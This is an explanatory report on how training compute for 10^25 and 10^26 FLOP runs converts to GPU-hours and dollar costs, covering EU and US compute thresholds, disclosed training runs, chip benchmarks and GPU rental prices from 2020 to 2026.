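# The dollar cost of a 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP training run, from 2020 to 2026 and after

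## From a FLOP count to a dollar figure

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second. Since 2023, legislators have used training compute to single out the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. A US executive order, since revoked, and laws in California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

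The cost of a 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP training run largely determines how many developers a law with that threshold can cover. If a run above the threshold costs $100 million, a few dozen organisations in the world can pay for one, whereas if it costs $1 million, a university department could. "Cost" here means the price, in nominal US dollars, of the computing for one final training run, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

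### Counting the operations

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token, and a simple rule gives the training compute to within a few percent in most cases:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model processes the token, takes two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much arithmetic, so it adds another four.

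Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is a dense model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported training it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 and less than half the American threshold of 10^26.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many sub-networks, the "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The formula should therefore count only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, so the correct count is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the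 model far above the threshold.

Besides Llama 3.1 405B, the models above 10^25 FLOP include OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), at roughly 2 × 10^25, and Google's Gemini Ultra (2023), at perhaps 5 × 10^25. Both figures are outside estimates, since neither company published a count. The figures for models above 10^26 are also outside estimates, such as several times 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 (2025). These estimates are based on the size of the cluster and the length of the run, and they may well be off by a factor of two.

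### The laws and their dollar clauses

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate models on other grounds. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act (secondary legislation), and a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it.

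On the same page, the Commission put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at "tens of millions of Euros". It cited *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, which is the short version of a study whose data end in December 2023. The Commission's estimate therefore reflects the chips and prices of the GPT-4 period rather than current ones.

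In the United States, the 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). By then, state legislators had started using the same threshold.

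California's first attempt, SB 1047, originally had no dollar figure. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the bill first covered any model trained with 10^26 FLOP, or any model with abilities similar to what 10^26 FLOP would have produced in 2024. An amendment then removed the second alternative and required that the computing also cost more than $100 million. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) found both conditions in the version of 3 July 2024 and traced the 10^26 threshold to Biden's order. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) has the developer calculate the cost from average market prices of cloud computing at the start of training. A separate clause covers anyone who fine-tunes a covered model (trains it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million.

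Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. On 29 September 2025 he approved its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the one based on the cost of the run. Instead, the heavier duties apply to developers who, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The compute count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so a developer can cross the threshold after the original run ends.

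New York followed the same path a few months later. The early text of the RAISE Act, Assembly bill 6453 in the New York Legislature, paired 10^26 with a compute cost above $100 million and, like SB 1047, measured that cost by average cloud prices. It set fines of up to 5 percent of the developer's total training compute cost for a first violation and up to 15 percent for later ones. The $100 million condition was still in the act when it was signed, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), which also noted reports that a deal between the governor and legislators would replace it. The amended New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced it with California's definition of a frontier model and California's $500 million revenue test. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, Governor Kathy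 Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These clauses are some evidence of what legislators believed a 10^26 run cost, though a floor in a two-part test need not equal anyone's best estimate. The surrounding documents are more direct. In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the covered models as ones that "cost at least $100 million in computing power to train". According to a statement reproduced in the California Legislature's floor analysis of SB 53, companies at this scale were spending "hundreds of millions of dollars". So the people drafting these bills seem to have had in mind a sum of $100 million or a few times that.

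Falling prices can take models out of a definition that includes a minimum dollar cost. A reader commenting on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a run of 10^26 FLOP costing $99 million would escape the original New York text, and that cheaper hardware would make the gap easier to exploit. With the dollar condition gone, cheaper computing removes no model from the definition and instead lets more developers reach the FLOP threshold, although the smaller ones have lighter duties.

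### The cost formula

Developers rent computing by the GPU-hour, one AI chip for one hour. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, the full version of the study that the Commission relied on, calculate the cost of a rented run as the price per chip-hour times the number of chip-hours. The hours follow from the FLOP count, which gives the whole formula:

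cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak FLOP/s is the chip's advertised top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

The H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. Assume 40% utilisation and a rent of $2 an hour:

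- 989 trillion × 0.40 is about 396 trillion operations per second.
- Over an hour that comes to 1.42 × 10^18 operations.
- 10^25 divided by 1.42 × 10^18 is about 7.0 million GPU-hours.
- At $2 each, the run costs about $14 million.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would take 29 days to complete the 10^25 run. Each term in the calculation is multiplied or divided, so a 10^26 run under the same assumptions takes 70 million GPU-hours and costs $140 million, not far from the figure legislative drafters in California and New York had in mind. The 10^25 run would cost almost $19 million at 30% utilisation, or $21 million at 40% utilisation and $3 an hour.

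Nvidia also advertises a BF16 speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, but this applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training doesn't meet this condition, so using the larger figure in the formula gives a cost estimate half as large as it should be.

The 40% is a round number for illustration. Disclosed runs suggest a somewhat lower figure, which gives about 8.1 million H100-hours per 10^25 FLOP, the conversion used in all later estimates. At $2 an hour, that is $16 million. The same conversion gives the break-even rent, the hourly price at which a run costs a given sum. For 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, it is $1.23 per H100-hour. Below that rent, a developer could have trained a model just over the compute threshold and stayed outside SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act (ignoring SB 1047's inflation adjustment). The break-even rent for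 SB 1047's fine-tuning clause, which set thresholds of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million, was only 41 cents. The bill's two clauses imply prices per FLOP that differ by a factor of three, which is another reason not to treat the dollar figures as careful forecasts.

According to BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*, the European Commission's guidelines let a developer estimate training compute either by tracking GPU usage or by calculating the operations from the model's architecture. The first method multiplies GPU-hours by the speed the chips achieved, which is roughly the reverse of converting a FLOP count into GPU-hours. The second uses the six-times rule or a refinement of it.

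### What the figure leaves out

The $14 million pays for only one successful run. Before that run, a developer trains smaller models, tests ideas that fail and restarts runs that go wrong. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute in total as the final run, which would raise the $14 million to between $17 million and $56 million. The range is wide because it rests on only three language models from 2020 to 2022 and general information about Meta's computing infrastructure. Staff are the other large cost. For four models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put researchers' and engineers' pay, including shares in the company, at 29 to 49% of the total cost of development. A developer without an experienced team therefore could not produce a competitive model for the price of the run alone.

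The rental price already includes electricity, servers and networking, so adding them again would count them twice. A company that owns its chips pays for these separately and usually has a lower cost per run. In the same study, estimates based on cloud prices were on average about twice as high as estimates for owners. But an owner must first buy the hardware. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's final run at $40 million and the purchase price of the hardware behind it at $800 million. The $40 million counts only the value the hardware lost during the run, plus energy.

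### Cheaper FLOP and better algorithms

When people say that training is getting cheaper, they may mean that the price of a FLOP is falling or that a model needs fewer FLOP to reach a given level of ability. The price of a FLOP falls when chips improve or rents drop, and this makes a 10^25 FLOP run cheaper. Better architectures, cleaner data and more efficient training methods reduce the number of FLOP needed, but they don't change the cost of a run fixed at 10^25 FLOP.

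Suppose a certain score on a mathematics test takes a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a year later a better method reaches the same score with 10^25 FLOP. At the rent and utilisation above, the cost of reaching that score has fallen from $42 million to $14 million. A 10^25 FLOP run still costs $14 million, but it now produces a better model.

This means abilities that once required a training run above a law's fixed FLOP threshold will eventually be available below it, whatever happens to chip rental prices. The original SB 1047 included an alternative test meant to address this problem, which covered models with abilities similar to those that 10^26 FLOP would have produced in 2024. The amendment that added the $100 million cost threshold removed that test. In Europe, the Commission can still designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities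 or impact match those of models above that threshold.

Some software improvements also lower the cost of a FLOP by keeping the chips busier. A team that raises utilisation from 35% to 45% cuts its GPU-hours, and its bill, by 22%. An H100's peak speed is also twice as high in the 8-bit format FP8 as in the 16-bit format BF16. The American statutes refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without regard to precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts toward 10^26 the same as a 16-bit one. A developer who can train in FP8 may therefore reach the same legal count for little more than half the rent.

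## How many GPU-hours a run takes: disclosed runs and benchmarks

The conversion rate of about 8.1 million H100-hours per 10^25 FLOP comes from two models whose developers published both the FLOP count and the hours for the training run. Dividing the hours by the FLOP count requires no guess about utilisation, because the hours already include most of the time that chips spent waiting.

### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

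*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the compute budget of Llama 3.1 405B as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the six-times rule. Meta's model card, available in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model, or 8.1 million per 10^25 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged 342 trillion FLOP/s over the run, or 35% of its BF16 peak.

Meta reports a higher utilisation while the job was running, between 38 and 43% depending on the stage, with 41% (about 400 trillion FLOP/s) for the main configuration on 16,384 chips. At 400 trillion FLOP/s without a break, the run would have taken 26.4 million GPU-hours, 4.4 million fewer than the model card lists. Downtime explains part of the difference. The job stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of faulty hardware, and Meta says only that the useful share of elapsed time was "higher than 90%".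 Training on very long texts was also slower, and the hours on the card may include the later training that turned the raw model into an assistant.

DeepSeek-V3 was a much smaller run, at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training, the main training stage, took 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 H800s, or about 54 days. The H800 is Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed in these formats but slower links between chips. The run again took 8.1 million GPU-hours per 10^25 FLOP and achieved 35% of the BF16 peak.

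The match is partly chance, and another team could easily have got a different figure. Meta trained a dense model in BF16, while DeepSeek trained a mixture-of-experts model and did most of its arithmetic in FP8. DeepSeek's utilisation was only 17% of the FP8 peak, which is twice the BF16 peak. At 35%, its run would have needed about 4 million hours per 10^25 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently because tokens must travel between chips to reach their experts, and each expert does a smaller piece of work at a time. The H800's slower links made this problem worse, though DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to overlap most of the traffic with computation. DeepSeek therefore gained speed from the number format but lost about as much to the design of the model and the hardware.

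### Other runs on the same generation of chips

Several other developers have published enough data to repeat the calculation. The H200 and the GH200 (which joins an H100-type chip to a CPU) have the same peak speed as the H100, so GPU-hours on all three are roughly comparable.

Meta's model card also lists 7.0 million H100-hours for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That is 11 million hours per 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a compilation of what Meta disclosed about its next generation, lists 5.0 million H100-hours for Llama 4 Scout, on about 40 trillion tokens, and 2.38 million for Llama 4 Maverick, on about 22 trillion. Both models have 17 billion active parameters, which gives between 10 and 13 million hours per 10^25 FLOP. According to the compilation, the token counts are approximate and miss some of the arithmetic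 involved in training on images, so utilisation was probably somewhat better than these figures suggest.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model from Switzerland, gives the most candid account. It puts the 70-billion-parameter version at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GH200-hours. The hours are an underestimate because they omit failures, downtime, early performance problems and the time needed to load the model onto the chips. With overheads, the developers think a realistic plan is 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GH200-hours, which is nearly 50% more.

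| Run | Chip | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per 10^25 FLOP | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.84 million | 8.1 million | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.66 million | 8.1 million | 35% |
| Apertus 70B, main run only | GH200 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 6 million | 8.9 million | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.38 million | 10.6 million | 26% |
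| Llama 3.1 70B | H100 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 7.0 million | 11.1 million | 25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | H100 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 million | 12.3 million | 23% |
| Apertus 70B, with overheads | GH200 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 8.8 million | 13.1 million | 21% |

Newer software has not closed the gap everywhere. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers the successor models, reports utilisation of 27 to 30% for the smaller model and 20 to 33% for the larger one while the jobs were running. It also notes that the Swiss supercomputer caps each chip at 660 watts, so the chips can't reach their advertised peak.

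An estimate of 8.1 million GPU-hours is therefore at the efficient end of what developers have disclosed. There is still reason to prefer it for a run of 10^25 FLOP, because Llama 3.1 405B is the only model in the table trained with more compute than that, and large dense models tend to keep chips busier than small or sparse ones. A team attempting its first run of this size, or training a very sparse model, would probably need 10 to 13 million hours, which would raise every H100-based estimate of its rental bill by 25% to 60%.

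### Earlier chips

For the A100, the H100's predecessor, the only evidence from a run above 10^25 FLOP is unofficial. Figures for GPT-4 that circulated in 2023, which OpenAI has not confirmed, describe a run of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP on 25,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days. That is 54 to 60 million GPU-hours, or 26 to 29 million per 10^25 FLOP. Given the A100's BF16 peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, this implies 31 to 35% utilisation, close to what Meta achieved on H100s two years later. If the figures are right, the faster chip accounts for nearly all of the threefold drop in GPU-hours per FLOP between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

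Smaller A100 runs give results on both sides of this range. *ALLaM* (2024), which covers a family of Arabic and English models, reports 135 to 167 trillion FLOP/s per A100, equivalent to 17 to 21 million GPU-hours per 10^25 FLOP. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a run of 235,000 A100-hours that averaged 21% utilisation in pre-training, with peaks of 31%. At that average, 10^25 FLOP would take 42 million hours. Quoting the peak instead of the average would overstate the run's throughput by about half.

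*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports training small reference models on both chips, at 157 to 201 trillion FLOP/s per A100 and 320 to 395 trillion per H100, excluding the very smallest models. The H100 was about twice as fast, although its peak is more than three times as high. Arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory and network speed, which makes each new chip harder to use fully. A well-tuned A100 run today could therefore take fewer GPU-hours than GPT-4's did, and some of the H100's advantage on paper would disappear.

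The figure for the V100, the chip of the GPT-3 period, is a rough estimate. The chip's 16-bit peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and utilisation at the time was around 20%, which gives 25 trillion FLOP/s per chip. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 110 million V100-hours. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, needed about a thirtieth of that.

### What benchmarks add

Benchmarks measure what a chip can do when specialists have tuned the software and nothing breaks. They give a lower limit on GPU-hours and a cleaner comparison between chips than runs by different teams do.

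*H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports training speeds for Llama 3 405B on 576 to 2,304 H100s, measured on Nvidia's own cluster with test scripts written by Nvidia. Utilisation in BF16 was about 54% at every size. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take 5.2 million H100-hours, 36% fewer than Meta's real run implies. Meta's run used seven times as many chips as the largest test, ran on older software, and lost time to crashes.

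Software accounts for a good part of that difference. Patel and Nishball found that BF16 utilisation when training a model of GPT-3's size on 128 H100s rose from 34% in January 2024 to 54% that December, with no change to the chips. The gains then seem to have slowed, at least for small models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama trained only slightly faster in April 2025 than in November 2024. Utilisation also depends on the cloud service. One of Google's older H100 services delivered utilisation 10% below average on a 70-billion-parameter model and 15 to 20% below average on a mixture-of-experts model, so the same run would take correspondingly more GPU-hours there.

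There is little data on real training runs using Blackwell, the generation of the B200, GB200 and GB300. According to Patel and Nishball, as of August 2025 nobody had completed a large training run on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips, because the software was immature and the copper connections inside the rack kept failing. They also estimated that a GB200 costs its owner about 1.6 times as much as an H100, so it saves money only if it does more than about 1.6 times as much work per hour.

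Most published chip comparisons come from Nvidia's entries in MLPerf Training, a set of tests in which entrants train a given model to a given accuracy as fast as they can. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the tests and publishes the times. In the November 2025 round, Nvidia completed the Llama 3.1 405B test in 18.79 minutes with 2,560 Blackwell chips, three times as fast as its earlier entries with the same number of H100-generation chips. Nvidia also claimed that the GB300, an improved Blackwell with more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, was more than four times as fast as the H100 generation. A full training run for a 405-billion-parameter model takes months, so the test times are a poor guide to total GPU-hours, but the speed ratio between chips applies reasonably well to full runs.

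A larger cluster finishes sooner but uses more GPU-hours, because its chips run at lower utilisation. The 2,560-chip entry used 802 GPU-hours, and an entry with 5,120 chips took 10 minutes, or 853 GPU-hours. In the June 2026 round, Nvidia reported 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200s, or 965 GPU-hours, even after several more months of work on the software.

The Korean company Upstage provides a check from outside Nvidia. It trained its Solar Open model on 19.7 trillion tokens with 60 B200 servers. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a training speed of 3,200 tokens per second on H200s and 4,000 after the move to B200s, a gain of only 25%. Engineering then brought a larger gain than the new chip had. Changes to the framework, the communication patterns and the code for the model's experts raised the speed to 7,200, or 2.25 times the H200 figure. Some of those changes would presumably have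 helped the H200s as well, so 2.25 probably overstates the B200's advantage.

That ratio is almost the same as the ratio of peak speeds, since the B200's BF16 peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s is 2.3 times the H100's. So it is fair to assume that a well-tuned B200 run can match the 35% utilisation of Llama 3.1 405B, which would mean about 3.6 million B200-hours per 10^25 FLOP. An untuned run could need nearly twice as many. No published Blackwell run has tested this assumption at this scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training Trinity Large on 2,048 B300s, but that run took only about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP (13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens).

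### How much FP8 and FP4 save

Switching from BF16 to FP8 doubles an H100's peak speed but speeds up training by only 30 to 60%. For Llama 3 405B, Patel and Nishball measured 43% utilisation in FP8 and 54% in BF16, which works out to 851 and 534 trillion FLOP/s, a speedup of 1.6 times. The speedup was about 1.5 times for the GPT-3-sized model with the December 2024 software, and 1.3 times for Llama 3 70B on 2,048 chips. Training in FP8 therefore cuts GPU-hours by roughly a quarter to nearly 40%.

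This is because lower precision speeds up the large matrix multiplications, but chips also spend time exchanging data, reading from memory and updating parameters. If matrix multiplications take three-quarters of the time and their speed doubles, the whole job runs 1.6 times as fast. Developers also keep sensitive steps in higher precision to protect the model's quality, so those steps don't speed up.

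FP4 follows the same pattern. Blackwell chips can do twice as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP8, and the GB300 can do three times as many. The November 2025 round of MLPerf was the first in which anyone trained in FP4, and Nvidia switched back to FP8 for the last few steps to recover accuracy. Nvidia's speed per Blackwell chip on Llama 3.1 405B rose 42% over the previous round, partly because of general software improvements. Dividing the threefold gain over the H100 generation by 1.42 leaves a gain of about 2.1 times, which is again close to the ratio assumed for the B200.

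FP4's longer-term value is uncertain because a ten-minute benchmark can't show whether a model trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits ends up as good as one trained in 8. DeepSeek-V3 showed that FP8 training can produce a strong model at a scale of 10^24 FLOP. MLPerf has no such result for FP4, so an estimate that relies on FP4 speeds for a 10^25 FLOP run is still a forecast.

FP8 training on Blackwell, by contrast, is already fast. Nvidia reported in June 2026 that a GB300 could process 6,338 tokens per second when training DeepSeek-V3, mostly in 8-bit formats. Software improvements alone had raised that speed by 27% over three months. DeepSeek's own run managed about 1,540 tokens per second per H800. By the six-times rule, the GB300 figure comes to 2.0 million GPU-hours per 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia measured a steady speed, without crashes or restarts, so this figure is best read as the minimum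 for current hardware and software.

### Hours that developers leave out

A published GPU-hour figure can omit much of a project's GPU time. *Pythia* (2023), on a suite of small research models, lists 136,070 A100-hours for training one model of each size. The developers trained two sets of models and then had to retrain both, so the total was 544,280 hours, four times as much. Unlike most developers, they published both figures. They calculated the hours by multiplying the time per training step by the number of steps and chips, which excludes downtime.

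*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports H200-hours only for the stages leading to the released model, and its developers state that the table leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. One row counts all the time the team held the cluster, including start-up and recovery, but the other rows may not. DeepSeek's 2.788 million hours for all stages of training likewise exclude earlier research and smaller trial runs. Leaving out research is consistent with the definition of cost used here, but leaving out failed attempts at the final run makes that run look cheaper than it was.

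Restarts are the largest hidden expense for big clusters. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) calculates the loss from each failure. The whole job stops for 10 to 15 minutes while someone notices the fault and the software restarts. The job then repeats the work done since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), which is on average half the interval between checkpoints. If Meta's restarts also took 10 to 15 minutes, its 466 interruptions in 54 days would have used 6 to 9% of the time, before counting repeated work. That is consistent with Meta's figure of more than 90% useful time.

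By the same arithmetic, a 10^26 FLOP run may take more than ten times as many GPU-hours as a 10^25 FLOP run. Meta's job stopped about every 2.8 hours on 16,384 chips. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 37,500 H100s would stop every 1.2 hours, and restarts of 10 to 15 minutes would take up 14 to 21% of the time. Some newer software lets the healthy part of a cluster continue while the rest recovers, though Nanos and colleagues measured a slowdown of more than 10% in early tests of one such system, TorchFT. Experienced cloud providers also keep 2 to 6% of their servers idle as spares and include that cost in the rent. The 10^26 figures below may therefore be 10 to 15% too low for H100s. No developer appears to have published the GPU-hours of a run that large.

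Disclosure is also selective. Companies that release their models openly publish GPU-hours more often than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. Developers also have a reason to keep the figures for an inefficient run private, so the published runs may be more efficient than the typical one. But the largest companies have the most experience with big clusters and might be more efficient than any published run.

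### Hours and cluster sizes by chip

A 90-day run lasts 2,160 hours, so dividing its GPU-hours by 2,160 gives the number of GPUs needed. At 8.1 million GPU-hours, a 10^25 FLOP run needs 3,750 H100s for 90 days, or about 6,000 with the overheads that the Apertus developers expected. The V100 and B200 rows are based on assumed utilisation, and the GB300 row is the lower limit from Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 test, with no allowance for lost time.

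| Chip | Basis | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP | GPU-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 in 90 days | Chips for 10^26 in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20% of 16-bit peak | 110 million | 1.1 billion | 51,000 | 510,000 |
| A100 | Unofficial GPT-4 figures | 26–29 million | 260–290 million | 12,000–13,000 | 120,000–130,000 |
| H100 | Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 | 8.1 million | 81 million | 3,750 | 37,500 |
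| B200 | 35% of BF16 peak | 3.6 million | 36 million | 1,650 | 16,500 |
| GB300 | Nvidia's test, mostly 8-bit | 2.0 million | 20 million | 910 | 9,100 |

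## What a GPU-hour has rented for: market prices from 2020 to 2026

A 10^25 FLOP run takes 8.1 million H100-hours, so each extra dollar of hourly rent adds about $8 million to its cost and $81 million to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of transactions with neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, or 29% higher. A 10^25 FLOP run would cost $22 million at the first price and $29 million at the second. Both prices can be accurate, because the same chip rents for different amounts depending on the seller, the length of the lease and the number of chips.

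### How prices are observed

The biggest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google), rent out AI chips alongside many other services. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius tend to charge less, and online marketplaces resell spare capacity from many owners. A customer can rent on demand, at a posted price for immediate use, or rent spare capacity for short periods at a spot price. Under a contract, the customer commits to a fixed term, from a few months to five years, at a price the two sides usually negotiate in private.

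Posted prices are the easiest to collect but a poor guide to what most customers pay. The research firm SemiAnalysis points out in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that most rental business is done under contracts of six months or longer. A provider typically sets an on-demand price and leaves it alone until too many of its chips are idle or all of them are rented. Posted prices therefore stay flat for months and then jump, often after contract prices have moved. During a shortage, the provider may have nothing left to rent at the posted price. The October median of $3.53 was also preliminary and came from only 36 listings by 34 providers.

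Spot quotes respond faster, but they cover only leftover capacity and can rise far above what most customers pay. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market.

Transaction indices record what buyers have paid. Ornn, which tracks computing prices, publishes them for several chips. Steve Hou, head of research at Silicon Data, another index provider, wrote in a June 2026 post that the company tracks "tens of thousands of data points". The post is quoted in *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the company's indices. The figures from both companies that reach the press are mostly for on-demand rentals, so they are weak evidence of what the largest AI companies pay under their multi-year contracts.

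SemiAnalysis estimates contract prices by polling more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. It publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which it checks against actual transactions. The free version covers one-year H100 contracts and assumes that the customer pays 25% in advance. The survey is the best public evidence on contracts, but its respondents have an interest in the price. SemiAnalysis also has a financial interest in the market, because it sells the full data and helps AI companies find chips to rent.

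The firm also publishes a second series. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes it as an hourly average of prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, with hyperscalers weighted more heavily. For the H100, the firm blends in its contract survey. The calculation rejects implausible jumps and temporarily carries forward the last price of any provider whose data are missing. This keeps errors out but could also delay the index's response to a real price change. In about April 2026 the B200 index stood at $3.68, roughly a quarter of the spot price some of Amazon's customers were paying.

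A price per GPU-hour also doesn't account for utilisation, so a slower service can cancel out a discount. *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*, on the Italian financial site Trading Center, gives a hypothetical example in which 100 chips for 100 hours at $4 cost $40,000. A 10% discount would save $4,000 if the job still took 100 hours, but if it took 120, the bill would rise to $43,200.

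### From the first list prices to the slump of 2025

Amazon's commonly quoted on-demand list prices per chip are about $3.06 an hour for a V100 in 2020, $4.10 for an A100 when Amazon introduced it late that year, and $12.29 for an H100 in 2023. Each is the price of an eight-chip server divided by eight. Confirming these figures would require Amazon's archived price pages.

TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm relaying another analysis, puts the average rent for an A100 at about $2.40 an hour, later falling to $1.65. Hyperscalers were still charging more than $4 when small competitors had cut their prices to $0.40. Even if these figures are right, few companies planning a large training run would have paid them.

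The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 set off a rush for chips, and the H100 reached customers in March 2023. According to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, H100 rents began at around $4.70 an hour and passed $8 as start-ups hurried to train models that would convince their investors. Nvidia's 2023 presentation to investors described a market for renting out H100s at $4 an hour.

Customers who committed for a year paid much less. SemiAnalysis puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 per GPU-hour in the first half of 2023 and $2.65 to $3.30 in the second half, when its composite index was $6.62. The extreme prices of the 2023 shortage therefore applied to customers who needed chips immediately. A developer with a one-year contract could have trained the same model for less than half as much, provided it could use the chips for the rest of the year.

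| Period | H100 composite index | One-year H100 contract, 25th to 75th percentile | Midpoint of contract range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
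| February 2026 | $2.83 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.08 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

Both series fell for two years. The composite index lost 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, and the midpoint of the contract range lost 43%, mostly during 2024. SemiAnalysis attributes the weak prices to the large stocks of chips that providers held while demand was only starting to accelerate. Providers cut prices to keep their chips busy before the next generation arrived. Demand from ordinary businesses was also disappointing, according to the analysis that TrendForce relayed. Companies that wanted a chatbot or a summarising tool bought access to finished models from OpenAI or Anthropic instead of renting chips.

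In 2025 most people in the market expected the H100's rental price to keep falling. Blackwell chips can do the same computing at a lower cost, so their arrival in large numbers should have made older chips cheaper to rent.

### The rebound of 2026

The one-year contract price of an H100 rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for running models. It says the market began to tighten in late 2025 as freely downloadable models spread, and that image and video generation and AI agents that carry out long tasks such as programming added to demand in early 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue, for instance, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion within about a quarter.

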